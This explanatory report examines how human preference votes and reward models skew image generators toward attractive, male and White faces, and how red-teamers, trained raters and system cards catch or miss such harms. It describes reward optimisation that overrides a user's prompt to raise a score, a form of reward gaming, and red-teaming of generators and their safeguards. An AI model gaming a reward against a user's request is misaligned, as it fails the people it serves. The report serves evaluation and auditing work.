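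The order of questions is a weakness of the study. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it first. Preferring the better-looking face also may not always be a mistake. It is a reasonable choice when people are asked for an aesthetic preference, but it doesn't answer a question about fidelity.

To see how such votes could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues fed them into 10,000 simulated Elo contests. When real photographs with an average attractiveness of 34 competed against generated faces averaging 68, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much smaller in that contest, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but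 the results don't suggest that voters favored photographs for being real.

Asking people to rank by fidelity instead of aesthetic preference barely reduced the lead of the attractive generated faces. They led by 131 points among people who ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 among those who ranked by fidelity, or about 68% and 66% of votes.

Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a weakness, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard. Arena voters judge landscapes and logos as well as faces, and the people in rival generators' images differ less in looks than the two sides did here. Still, if such faces decided one vote in ten and the other nine split evenly, the generator with the better-looking people would win 51.7% of votes. That is a lead of 12 rating points, three times the gap between the top two models in Arena's art category.

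### From votes to reward models

A reward model learns from which pictures raters chose, so it can learn this preference too. Mannering and colleagues used an editing program to strengthen or weaken one trait at a time in 100 face images, such as smiling, chubbiness or attractiveness. They then measured how closely each reward model's score tracked the strength of the edit.

| Reward model | Ratings behind it | Correlation of score with attractiveness |
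|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Later version of the Human Preference Dataset | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Votes on generated and real images | 0.52 |
| MPS | Ratings on several dimensions | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | ImageRewardDB | 0.30 |

For every model except ImageReward, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of the 40 traits tested. It was not in the top five for CLIP, the caption-matching program from which several of these models were trained. This suggests that their preference for attractiveness came from the ratings.

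ImageReward's lower figure fits the idea that instructions matter, since its raters had to consider fidelity, the match to the text and harmlessness. But ImageReward also started from a different program, and a comparison of five models can't separate the two explanations.

Editing a face to make it more attractive may also change other things, such as the smoothness of the image. Real photographs avoid that problem, but most of these reward models were not trained on any. HPSv3 was, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on two sets of photographs with attractiveness labels. The effect is real, but attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

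In one demonstration, four reward models scored an attractive face from a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion higher than an unattractive one from OpenAI's much newer GPT Image 2, even though the Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises and odd teeth. This is a single hand-made example, but it shows that a reward model can rank a visibly worse picture higher.

Scores also vary with race and gender. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used sets of matched images in which the people differ mainly in those two respects. They paired each image with a caption such as "a photo of a doctor" and fitted a regression:

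score = baseline + race effect + gender effect + effect of the combination + leftover variation

If a reward model measured only quality, the three middle terms should be close to zero. They often weren't, and captions about occupations produced the largest gaps. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. But men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women's faces didn't score higher for mostly male jobs.

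HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even with captions such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a question-answering program to check whether a picture matches its caption, ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for flattering captions and below them for unflattering ones.

The racial ranking may not hold for other kinds of images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) scored generated scenes of people doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or fishing. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of seven groups, and HPSv2.1 also scored them below average. The matched sets are also imperfect, because some images differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

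### What a higher score does to a picture

A skewed score does little harm until someone uses it to choose or change pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the random noise from which a picture starts. The generator produces a picture and the reward model scores it. ReNO then calculates which small changes to the noise would raise the score, applies them, and runs the generator again. After 100 rounds, the picture shows what the reward model scores highly.

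One experiment used ordinary prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". A classifier checked the pictures for sexual or otherwise unsafe content before and after the researchers optimised for PickScore. The share it flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over three generators. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

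The team counted everything the classifier rated above "neutral", so many of those pictures may be only mildly sexual. The classifier may also flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the separate measurement of skin is useful. The bans and blocked phrases in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset PickScore was trained on, didn't prevent the effect. They also didn't keep out all child sexual abuse material, which an earlier audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found in the dataset.

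A safety rater could object to a picture of a woman eating pizza with her clothes removed, but couldn't tell from that one picture that this happens to women more often than to men.

The next experiment tested whether optimising an image for a higher score changed the apparent race of the person in it. The researchers first searched for starting noise that, with a neutral prompt such as one for a doctor in a hospital, would produce an image of a person of a chosen race and gender. They then optimised that noise for a higher score and had a program classify the person again. With ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the people first classified as Black were reclassified as White. Across all non-White groups, 89% were reclassified as White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP.

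The generator's own tendencies may explain some of these changes, but probably not all of them. Finding noise that yields a Black doctor from a neutral prompt took hundreds of careful steps, and almost any further change might return the picture to what the generator usually produces. That would pull results in the same direction whether the score was raised or lowered, so the researchers also ran the process in reverse, lowering the score. Non-White people then stayed non-White more often, and with HPS and ImageReward, more people changed to Black.

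Human ratings can't be the full explanation either. CLIP was trained on captioned images, not preference votes, and optimising for its score still made more than a third of non-White people appear White. The experiment also used CLIP to classify the results, so CLIP's errors could affect both the pictures and the count. All three generators produce a picture in a single step, and the researchers leave other kinds of generator and ordinary training to future work.

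Optimising for a score can override the user's request. Mannering and colleagues used the same noise method with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A program that rates attractiveness from 0 to 1 gave faces from the generator PixArt-α an average of 0.15 before optimisation and 0.87 after. The HPSv2.1 score rose even though the pictures fitted the prompt worse.

They also trained two older generators directly on reward-model scores, and the faces from both became more attractive, younger and more often female. This supports the suggestion that preference training is one cause of the unusually attractive faces in the audit of 27 generators. At least 10 of the 18 models on Arena's open-weight image leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through some form of preference training. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five didn't make it clear.

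### How a small preference becomes a near-uniform output

Training changes the generator itself, so its effects can be larger than those of altering one picture. Developers usually want higher scores without losing everything else the generator can do. They therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and train the generator to maximise

average score − β × distance from the original model

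The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its original one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new generator. The number β sets how much this distance counts.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the standard derivation of the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't bring any improvement. That is true only if the quantity

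score − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

is the same for every output. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Now suppose that raters compare pictures of doctors that are equally good, and choose the man in 55 of every 100 pairs that show a man and a woman. A reward model trained with the usual loss learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of those odds, ln(55/45), which is 0.2. If the original generator draws men and women equally often and β is 0.05, the odds of drawing a man become

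exp(0.2 / 0.05) = exp(4) ≈ 55 to 1

or about 98 men for every 2 women. The raters were nearly evenly divided, but the generator almost never draws a woman.

| β | Men, if the original drew 50% men | Men, if the original drew 20% men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% |

If the generator starts out drawing men and women equally often and the penalty strength β is 1, it ends up drawing men exactly as often as raters chose them. With a weak penalty, even a generator that mostly drew women at first ends up drawing almost only men.

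If men score 0.2 and women 0, an even split averages 0.1 and the 98-to-2 split averages 0.196. That gain of 0.096 is tiny, but it exceeds the 0.03 penalty for the shift, so training favors it. Anyone who compared the old and new generators by average score would see a slight improvement.

The example ignores differences in quality among pictures of men and among pictures of women. If scores within both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the split is still 98 to 2. If one group's scores vary more, that group's share grows, because the exponential gives extra weight to its best pictures. Real training also stops before reaching the exact optimum, so the table shows the split that training pushes toward, not the one any particular generator will produce.

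This collapse can happen even when the training works perfectly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings, including a weak KL penalty, the optimal solution concentrates on few outputs, so a better training algorithm would only reach that solution faster.

Experiments with real image generators show the same loss of variety. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained a version of Stable Diffusion on PickScore, with and without the penalty. Without it, different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. With it, the pictures stayed varied, and the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.31, compared with 23.41 for the version without a penalty. So the penalty cost almost nothing in score, though it did make training slower. (The project's β was 0.01, but PickScore runs on a different scale from the table above, so the values can't be compared.)

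In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that two training methods raised the HPSv2.1 score of the generator FLUX from 0.310 to 0.361 and 0.367. The resulting models drew near-identical faces even when the prompts described different people, and a measure of how many artistic styles they covered fell from 0.179 to 0.130 and 0.044. A third method kept the variety but slightly lowered the HPSv2.1 score.

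A strong penalty protects variety by keeping the generator close to the original, but the original may be skewed too. If 90% of the people the original draws are men, and images of men and women score equally, the formula leaves the share at 90%.

Training on ratings can strengthen a stereotype or reduce it, depending on the reward model. Cai and colleagues trained a video generator in which about 90% of people were men when the prompt didn't specify gender. Training on HPSv2.0, which clearly scored men higher, raised that share to 96%. Training on PickScore and HPSv2.1, which scored women slightly higher on average, lowered it to 69% and 61%, respectively, because their bias toward women partly offset the generator's bias toward men.

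The same study checked whether these differences came from the votes. Raters for the Human Preference Dataset favoured men in 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic users favoured women in 11 of 18. The reward models trained on each set of votes lean the same way, but either count could be due to chance, so the evidence linking votes to scores is weaker than the evidence linking scores to videos.

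### Correcting the scores

Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test a remedy, but the other teams did.

Mannering and colleagues corrected the score after the reward model had produced it. They trained a program to predict how attractive a face is, then added an adjustment proportional to that prediction:

new score = old score + b × predicted attractiveness + c

They chose b and c so that the new score would carry as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The new correlation was 0.11 or lower in all 20 combinations of generator and reward model.

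The correction is easy to apply, but the test was lenient. The program that supplied the correction also supplied the attractiveness ratings used to check it, so any bias the program misses would not show up in the results. The program agreed with human yes-or-no labels on 81% of photographs. The researchers also didn't train a generator on the corrected scores. Even a small remaining gap could have a large effect if the generator is trained with a weak penalty.

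Chen and colleagues did train a generator on corrected scores. They noticed that HPSv2.1 scores glossy pictures too highly, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. They had a computer learn a general adjustment to the numbers that represent the prompt, rather than picking words by hand, then trained FLUX on the adjusted score. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score still rose, to 0.343, while faces and artistic styles became more varied than in the original FLUX. Their tests covered faces, styles, layout and lighting, but not the shares of women or racial groups, so it's unclear whether the method helps with stereotypes.

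Cai and colleagues built a reward model with the opposite bias, rather than a neutral one, because the video generator was already so skewed toward men. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures, with one picture of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity, and labelled the woman as the winner every time. They then mixed in ordinary pairs from the Human Preference Dataset. Training the generator on this model lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%.

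That choice is consistent with the formula, but the formula also implies a risk of overcorrecting. With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.11 in women's favour would turn an output of 90% men into an even split, while a gap of 0.2 would turn it into 86% women. Only counting the men and women in the generator's output would show which had happened.

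## What did red-teamers flag that trained raters did not confirm?

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to find a system's faults by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A red-teamer writes the prompts, sees everything the generator returns, and can change a word and try again. She might so notice things that a rater who gets only one finished picture can't.

In a public red-teaming challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, trained raters checked everything the red-teamers submitted, so the two groups' judgments can be compared. The proposal, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), notes that red-teaming usually falls to a limited number of crowdworkers or experts employed by industry labs. The organisers opened theirs to anyone, hoping that more varied people would find more varied harms. The first round ran from July to October 2023, so its image generators are long out of date, but the two groups' judgments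 of the pictures are still informative.

### How the challenge worked

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, in which volunteers looked for prompts that sound harmless but produce harmful pictures. For each prompt, the website returned up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the generators' names. A volunteer who found a harmful picture selected it, ticked boxes for the type of harm and the group it targeted, and rewrote the prompt to describe what the picture showed.

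Of the 214 people who tried the site, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One person submitted 566 of them, so the totals partly reflect that person's habits.

Five raters, drawn from 14 professionals trained in safety annotation, then checked each pair. They saw the prompt and only the picture the volunteer had selected, and answered much the same questions as the volunteer. A volunteer earned 0.2 points for every rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers also raised the scores of volunteers whose submissions were varied.

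| Type of harm | Submitters | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups, harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

The volunteer submitters and the raters largely agreed about sexual content but barely agreed about stereotypes. Submitters marked 407 submissions as stereotypes, while a majority of raters marked only three. Those three may not be among the 407, because the rater columns count labels on all submissions, including ones the submitter had filed under another category.

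Neither haste nor carelessness explains the gap. Raters spent just over five minutes per item on average, excluding times of 25 minutes or more. Even the fastest rater averaged about three minutes and ten seconds, compared with four seconds per pair in the mobile-app votes. The researchers also mixed in items with known answers, and raters correctly judged whether the picture was safe on 92% of them.

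### Why did the stereotypes disappear?

Quaye and colleagues suggest that what people consider a stereotype depends heavily on their background and lived experience, and they think their raters were probably much less diverse than the volunteers. Some submissions fit this explanation well. One group of pictures showed Black people with foods from an old racist caricature, and others showed believers breaking the rules of their religion. Like the plate of beef in front of a Hindu deity, these pictures can look harmless to a rater without the right background.

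Raters also rarely agreed with one another about which pictures were stereotyped. Of the 150 pictures that any rater called stereotyped, 128 got that label from only one rater, compared with 36 of the 828 that any rater called sexual.

Another possibility is that submitters had seen a dozen pictures and each rater saw one. Suppose a volunteer asks for a person doing some job and gets 12 men. If the generators drew men and women equally often, all 12 would be the same sex only about once in 2,000 tries, so she has good reason to suspect a skew. But the site accepts only one picture, so she submits one man and ticks "stereotypes and bias". The rater sees one picture of a man at work and finds nothing wrong with it.

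This is an inference that can't be tested with this data. Every submitter saw the whole set and every rater saw one picture, but the two groups also differed in background, training and incentives. Separating these explanations would require showing all 12 pictures to some raters and a single picture to each of the rest.

Some evidence hints at this. The words most closely tied to bias submissions include "job", "typical", "person" and "poor", along with several nationalities. Prompts with these words leave the person's looks to the generator, as an audit's neutral prompts do. Some volunteers also reported that the generators depicted African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones, which can only be noticed by comparing images of different landmarks.

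The results for hate suggest that the number of pictures raters saw doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A hate symbol is visible in one picture, so seeing the other eleven shouldn't matter much. Yet submitters marked 36 pictures as hateful, and a majority of raters agreed on only four. Something else must have kept raters from agreeing about hate, and it may have affected their ratings of stereotypes too.

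The rating form may partly explain why raters did not confirm some of what red-teamers flagged. According to the paper's appendix, raters first said whether the picture was safe, and only those who answered "unsafe" or "unsure" then marked the type of harm. A rater who thought a picture was clichéd but basically harmless would never have reached the box for stereotypes.

That description doesn't quite fit the published counts. According to the appendix, raters saw the question about targeted groups under the same condition. Yet at least three raters marked something about body type on 1,351 pictures, while only about 1,070 pictures had three or more raters who didn't call them safe. Some raters must have answered the question about groups after calling a picture safe, and they may have answered the question about harm as well.

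Answers to the same question show that raters did look at who was in the pictures. At least three raters per picture marked gender on 994 pictures, while submitters marked it on 187. The raters probably thought the question asked which traits were visible, not which were targeted. So they noticed that a picture showed a woman but didn't conclude that it stereotyped women.

Finally, submitters may have ticked the box too freely. They had written the prompts and knew what they hoped to find, and the bonus for reporting several types of harm gave them some reason to add a label. But the bonus can hardly account for most of the 407, because it was small and went only to the people whose submissions were most varied.

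Differences in background probably explain a good part of the gap, given how much the raters disagreed among themselves. The contribution of the eleven missing pictures is unknown. In DIVE, a deliberately varied pool of raters re-rated 1,000 Nibbler items, which is relevant to the effect of background but not to that of the missing pictures.

Software did no better than the raters on stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues ran the pictures through seven automatic safety classifiers, then looked at the pictures that at least two raters had placed in a category and that most raters hadn't called safe. The classifiers caught over 99% of the sexual pictures, 59% of the violent ones, and only 4 of the 17 stereotyped ones.

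### What have developers' own red teams tested?

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes the risks they tested for and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's cards from 2025 and 2026 cover image, video and speech generators, and they differ a lot in how much human red-teaming they report.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives the fullest account of image testing. It covers the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that March. After internal tests, OpenAI gave the generator to outside red-teamers from its own network and from the data company Scale AI, and let them use whatever tricks they liked. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that measured how often the system avoided producing content that broke OpenAI's rules and how often it complied with requests that the rules allow.

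With only the prompt and picture filters on, 4.5% of the tests ended in a forbidden output and 5.9% in a needless refusal. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden outputs fell to 2.9%, but needless refusals rose to 14.4%.

Neither measure would detect that a generator draws too many men, since no rule forbids a picture of a man. OpenAI measured that separately by running each prompt 20 times and classifying the people in the images. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 79% of the people were men, down from 86% with the older DALL·E 3. The share classed as white fell from 90% to 67%.

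For 54% of these prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce such a set for about one in half a million prompts.

The card also gives a score for balance, the Shannon entropy. If a share p of the people are men, it is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. A share of 79% men gives 0.74, which sounds fairly balanced, but the card reports 0.27. The likely reason is that OpenAI calculated the score for each prompt and then averaged. A generator that draws only men for some jobs and only women for others can look balanced overall while scoring zero on every job.

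On harassment, OpenAI concedes that users may bully someone in ways that only the intended victim would recognise. Red-teamers and raters cannot detect this kind of bullying.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a generator of video with sound, gives more attention to consent. Outside testers tried to make the generator produce sexual content, gore, extremism, self-harm and political persuasion, and they tested the rules on using people's likenesses. OpenAI again turned their prompts into an automated test. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't.

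Those figures cover sexual content, which OpenAI can forbid for everybody. They don't measure how often the system would put a clothed person into an ordinary scene without permission. Instead of judging each video for that, Sora 2 at launch blocked videos of real people, except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo. This rule is sensible because a video doesn't show whether the person consented. The card calls unauthorised use of likeness "highly context dependent" and says that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content.

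Human red-teamers are less prominent in the 2026 image cards. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader judged 3,112 pictures made from prompts designed to break the rules, and OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgments on each. The grader found 685 violations, of which the safeguards caught 658. In a mode where the model reasons before drawing, the grader found 464 violations in 6,944 pictures, and the safeguards caught 406. OpenAI correctly reports about 99% safe output in both modes, but in the reasoning mode the safeguards missed one in eight violations. The percentage stayed high because a smaller share of the pictures in that mode broke the rules.

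Having a picture judged ten times reduces random error somewhat but adds no evidence about consent. Showing the grader ten pictures from the same prompt would have given them a chance to notice a skew. The card mentions one human reviewer, a bioweapons expert who checked whether pictures such as infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. The card reports another automated test and no human red-teaming. The two new models let through a forbidden picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, and chance could explain the difference. But the table has no row for deepfakes. It groups fabricated or compromising pictures of real people under "Other" with religious satire and attempts to trick the system,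 so readers can't tell how often the pictures of real people got through.

For speech, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how internal and external red-teamers tested the voice models in several languages, first before any safety training and then in two later rounds. The risks they tested included impersonation, identifying speakers by voice, scams and manipulation. OpenAI found that the models already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation, and concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. That is reassuring about these models, but GPT-Live is designed for conversation, and somebody who wants to fake a grandson's voice would probably use a tool built for cloning.

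Voice tests need more than the generated clip. Futurism reported that OpenAI published a recording in 2024 in which GPT-4o shouted "No!" and then continued in an imitation of the user's voice. To a rater who had not also heard the user speak, the imitation would sound like an ordinary human voice, so the fault would not be obvious.

| Generator | Human testers named | Result for real people's likeness | Group skew reported |
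|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images | Outside red-teamers | No separate figure | Yes |
| Sora 2 | Outside red-teamers | Sexual videos only | No |
| Images 2.0 | A bioweapons expert | No separate figure | No |
| GPT-Live | Internal and outside red-teamers | Complied with voice-cloning rules | No |
| Images 2.5 | None | Combined with other harms | No |

All five cards come from OpenAI, whose *Deployment safety* page already lists newer ones for Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. Outside researchers have tested two rival image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that image generators were relatively safe in regulated risk categories but brittle when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous.

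### Does red-teaming have the same blind spot?

Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset covers "instance harms but not distributional harms", meaning harms in particular pictures but not skews across many. They attribute this to the prompts people submitted. The rules of the challenge probably contributed, because each submission was a single picture and earned points only if raters found it unsafe. Volunteers could therefore do little with a skew they had spotted, though they could expect close to full marks for a nude.

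*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that after four rounds the collection held 6,105 prompts, with sexual prompts eight times as common as hateful ones. Scoring may not be the whole reason, since sexual pictures may have been easier to get.

Developers narrow the search in a similar way when they turn red-teamers' conversations into a pass-or-fail test of outputs against written rules. The test leaves out anything a red-teamer noticed by comparing pictures, unless a rule covers it.

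Quaye and colleagues also criticise companies' private red-teaming because it gives the public no shared benchmark and little say in what counts as safe enough, and because small teams fill the gaps with automated attacks that miss subtle harms. By contrast, when OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator, prompts written by a program gave results similar to those from human red-teamers, which OpenAI took as a sign that its rules work consistently. But the program wrote its prompts from those same rules. The similar results suggest that the safeguards enforce the rules about equally well against people and programs, but they don't show whether the rules leave something out.

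Opening red-teaming to the public helps only if the public takes part. More than 70% of Nibbler's first-round participants came from North America and Europe, and none came from Africa, so the organisers ran a recruitment campaign in sub-Saharan Africa for the second round.

Consent is also hard for red-teamers to test, but for a different reason. They can tell a generator that the person in a photo hasn't consented, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, but most people who misuse a photo have no reason to say so. If a red-teamer uploads a colleague's photo without mentioning consent and the generator complies, she can't tell whether it failed, because someone who had the colleague's consent could have made the same request.

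Much of the blind spot for stereotypes comes from how organisers collect results, which they could change. Nibbler already generated up to 12 images per prompt. Its organisers could have let volunteers submit the whole set and shown it to the raters, though this would have given raters more images to view in a job that is already unpleasant.

Red-teamers also find problems that an auditor wouldn't have thought to measure, because an auditor has to choose in advance what to count, such as gender, skin tone or beards. Nibbler's volunteers chose "no concrete attack" or "other" as the method for 56% of their submissions, and their written comments led the researchers to add two categories of failure that weren't on the form. One was gaps in the generators' knowledge of particular religions, cultures and histories, including the uneven treatment of landmarks, which an auditor could now measure.

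A defender of red-teaming can reasonably say that it was meant to do only part of the job, and that someone else should count who appears across many images. OpenAI did both the red-teaming and the counting in March 2025. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so a default too subtle to notice in one picture could recur many times. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no measure of group skew. OpenAI may still run that test privately, but the cards don't show whether the newer generators still draw 20 men in a row.

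## Do more varied raters with room to explain themselves see more?

The trained raters who checked Nibbler's pictures confirmed almost none of the stereotypes that red-teamers had reported. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 of Nibbler's prompt-image pairs to a much more varied group. In the resulting dataset, DIVE, raters still judged one picture at a time, but they had different answer options from Nibbler's raters.

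The team recruited 637 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a site for online studies. It filled 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair got about 32 ratings. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the picture, then how harmful other people would find it. They could also tick types of harm, write comments, or answer "unsure" and explain that they lacked the cultural background.

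The groups are broader than their names. "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians, and "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East. All the raters spoke fluent English and had at least some education beyond school, so they could still all fail to notice that a picture would offend farmers in northern Ghana.

Agreement among raters was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low partly because of how the team chose the pairs.

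### Pairs chosen for disagreement

Each Nibbler pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from Nibbler's trained raters, known as policy raters. Within each combination of harm and topic, Rastogi and colleagues first took pairs with three "unsafe" verdicts, then pairs with two, four, one, five and six, in that order.

| "Unsafe" verdicts out of six | Pairs in Nibbler | Pairs in DIVE |
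|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,768 | 366 |
| 2 | 447 | 228 |
| 3 | 219 | 165 |
| 4 | 196 | 134 |
| 5 | 281 | 52 |
| 6 | 2,308 | 55 |

Pairs that everyone had called unsafe make up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of DIVE. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but the agreement score of 0.24 therefore describes hard cases. People would presumably agree more about an ordinary batch of pictures.

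The selection also makes policy raters look worse. Suppose varied raters find 100 pictures harmful and policy raters catch 80 of them, a miss rate of 20%. Removing 60 of the pictures both groups caught leaves 40, of which policy raters caught 20. Their miss rate rises to 50%, although no ratings have changed.

### What policy raters and filters missed

Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with the majority verdict of the policy raters and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters and both classifiers often missed bias, the category that covers stereotypes and hate. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed harm less often in sexual and violent pictures, and ShieldGemma did so only in sexual ones. The three unanimously passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) and unanimously flagged only 16. They unanimously passed 38% of the sexual pairs and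 35% of the violent ones.

To count misses, the team reduced the DIVE raters' scores to a single answer for each pair. It took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which favours a verdict of harm, and then the most common of these scores across raters. On average, about 15 of the 32 raters had given that score. A "miss" therefore means that a policy rater or classifier disagreed with the largest group of raters, which was usually less than half of them.

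The policy raters differed from DIVE's in more than background. They had safety training, answered a different question, and numbered five per picture instead of 32. Rastogi and colleagues didn't record the policy raters' demographics, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from diversity.

Comparing groups within DIVE is more informative, since everyone filled in the same form. The team repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for pairs that only one side would flag. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs (about 6% of them) that the other raters would probably have passed. White raters would probably have passed 17 that the others flagged.

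A more varied pool catches additional harms, but demographic labels predict individual judgments poorly, so one rater can't stand in for another of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreed with one another at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), a reanalysis, found that age, gender and ethnicity accounted for about 9% of the consistent differences between DIVE's raters.

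Saakyan and colleagues also sorted raters into four broad cultural groups, based mainly on where they were born. For 123 of the 887 DIVE pairs they could test (14%), only one group leaned towards calling the picture unsafe. This figure may overstate the hidden harm, because any score above zero counts as "unsafe" and two such scores from three raters can be enough for a group to lean that way. With a stricter cutoff, the rate across all the datasets they examined fell from roughly 10% to 3%.

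Asking raters about harm to other people may recover some of what a narrow pool would miss. In the companion analysis by Wang and colleagues, Black raters scored harm to themselves at 1.09 on average, and White raters at 0.70. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. However, the form didn't define "others", and raters may not think of objections they have never heard.

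### What raters wrote

Wang and colleagues read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left. Comments were optional, and a third of raters left none. Ninety people, a seventh of the raters, wrote more than 20 comments each, which made up at least a third of the total.

The comments suggest that nudity often crowded out other concerns. Recognising a stereotype takes more thought than spotting nudity, and a rater who has already called a picture sexual may see no need to add that it also demeans secretaries. One rater did raise both concerns unprompted, writing that a picture of a secretary played on the idea that secretaries are women and on a sexualised view of them. Wang and colleagues suggest asking raters for a primary and a secondary concern.

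Some raters counted glitches, such as distorted faces, as harm. This should matter less as generators improve, but Wang and colleagues warn that glitches may persist in images of groups the generators depict poorly. They propose asking raters separately how distorted an image is and whether the distortion makes it harmful. Other raters objected to the prompt rather than the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," a distinction that a harm score alone would not show.

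The picture in which everyone was Black prompted some of the most useful remarks. One rater compared it to police line-up photos, and another pointed out that other races were missing. If the generator had drawn each man in a separate picture and each rater had seen only one, nobody could have made either remark.

### People judging pictures of their own group

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan showed people 50 pictures at once, all made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now an old model. In late 2023, 133 crowdworkers chose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and ranked those 20 by how well they fit the workers' expectations. The team also interviewed 14 users about pictures of their own nationality or gender.

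The crowdworkers' expectations often differed from what the generator typically drew. Software ranked one picture as the third most similar to the rest of the set, yet 55 of the 74 people who included it put it in the bottom two rows. This mismatch does not show harm, and these participants weren't judging their own group.

The interviews come closer to identifying harm. A Bangladeshi woman looked at the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh" and asked whether the prompt had said "man", because she saw no women. Anyone shown all 50 pictures could have noticed that. She also recognised the people as stereotypical villagers, which takes some knowledge of Bangladesh. In the pictures of Bangladeshi women, she found nobody who looked like they were from her own Indigenous community, which an outsider would probably have missed even after seeing the whole set.

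Her disappointment is good evidence of how the pictures affect her, but weaker evidence that the generator is skewed. A group that makes up 1% of a country would be missing from a random sample of 50 people about 60% of the time, so an auditor would need several hundred pictures to tell whether the generator leaves her community out.

Stable Diffusion replaces pictures it classifies as too sexual with black squares. A Venezuelan woman looked at 50 of its pictures of Venezuelan women, and 8 were black. She was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task. The filter had blocked those eight pictures as intended, but only someone looking at the whole set could see how often the generator sexualised women like her.

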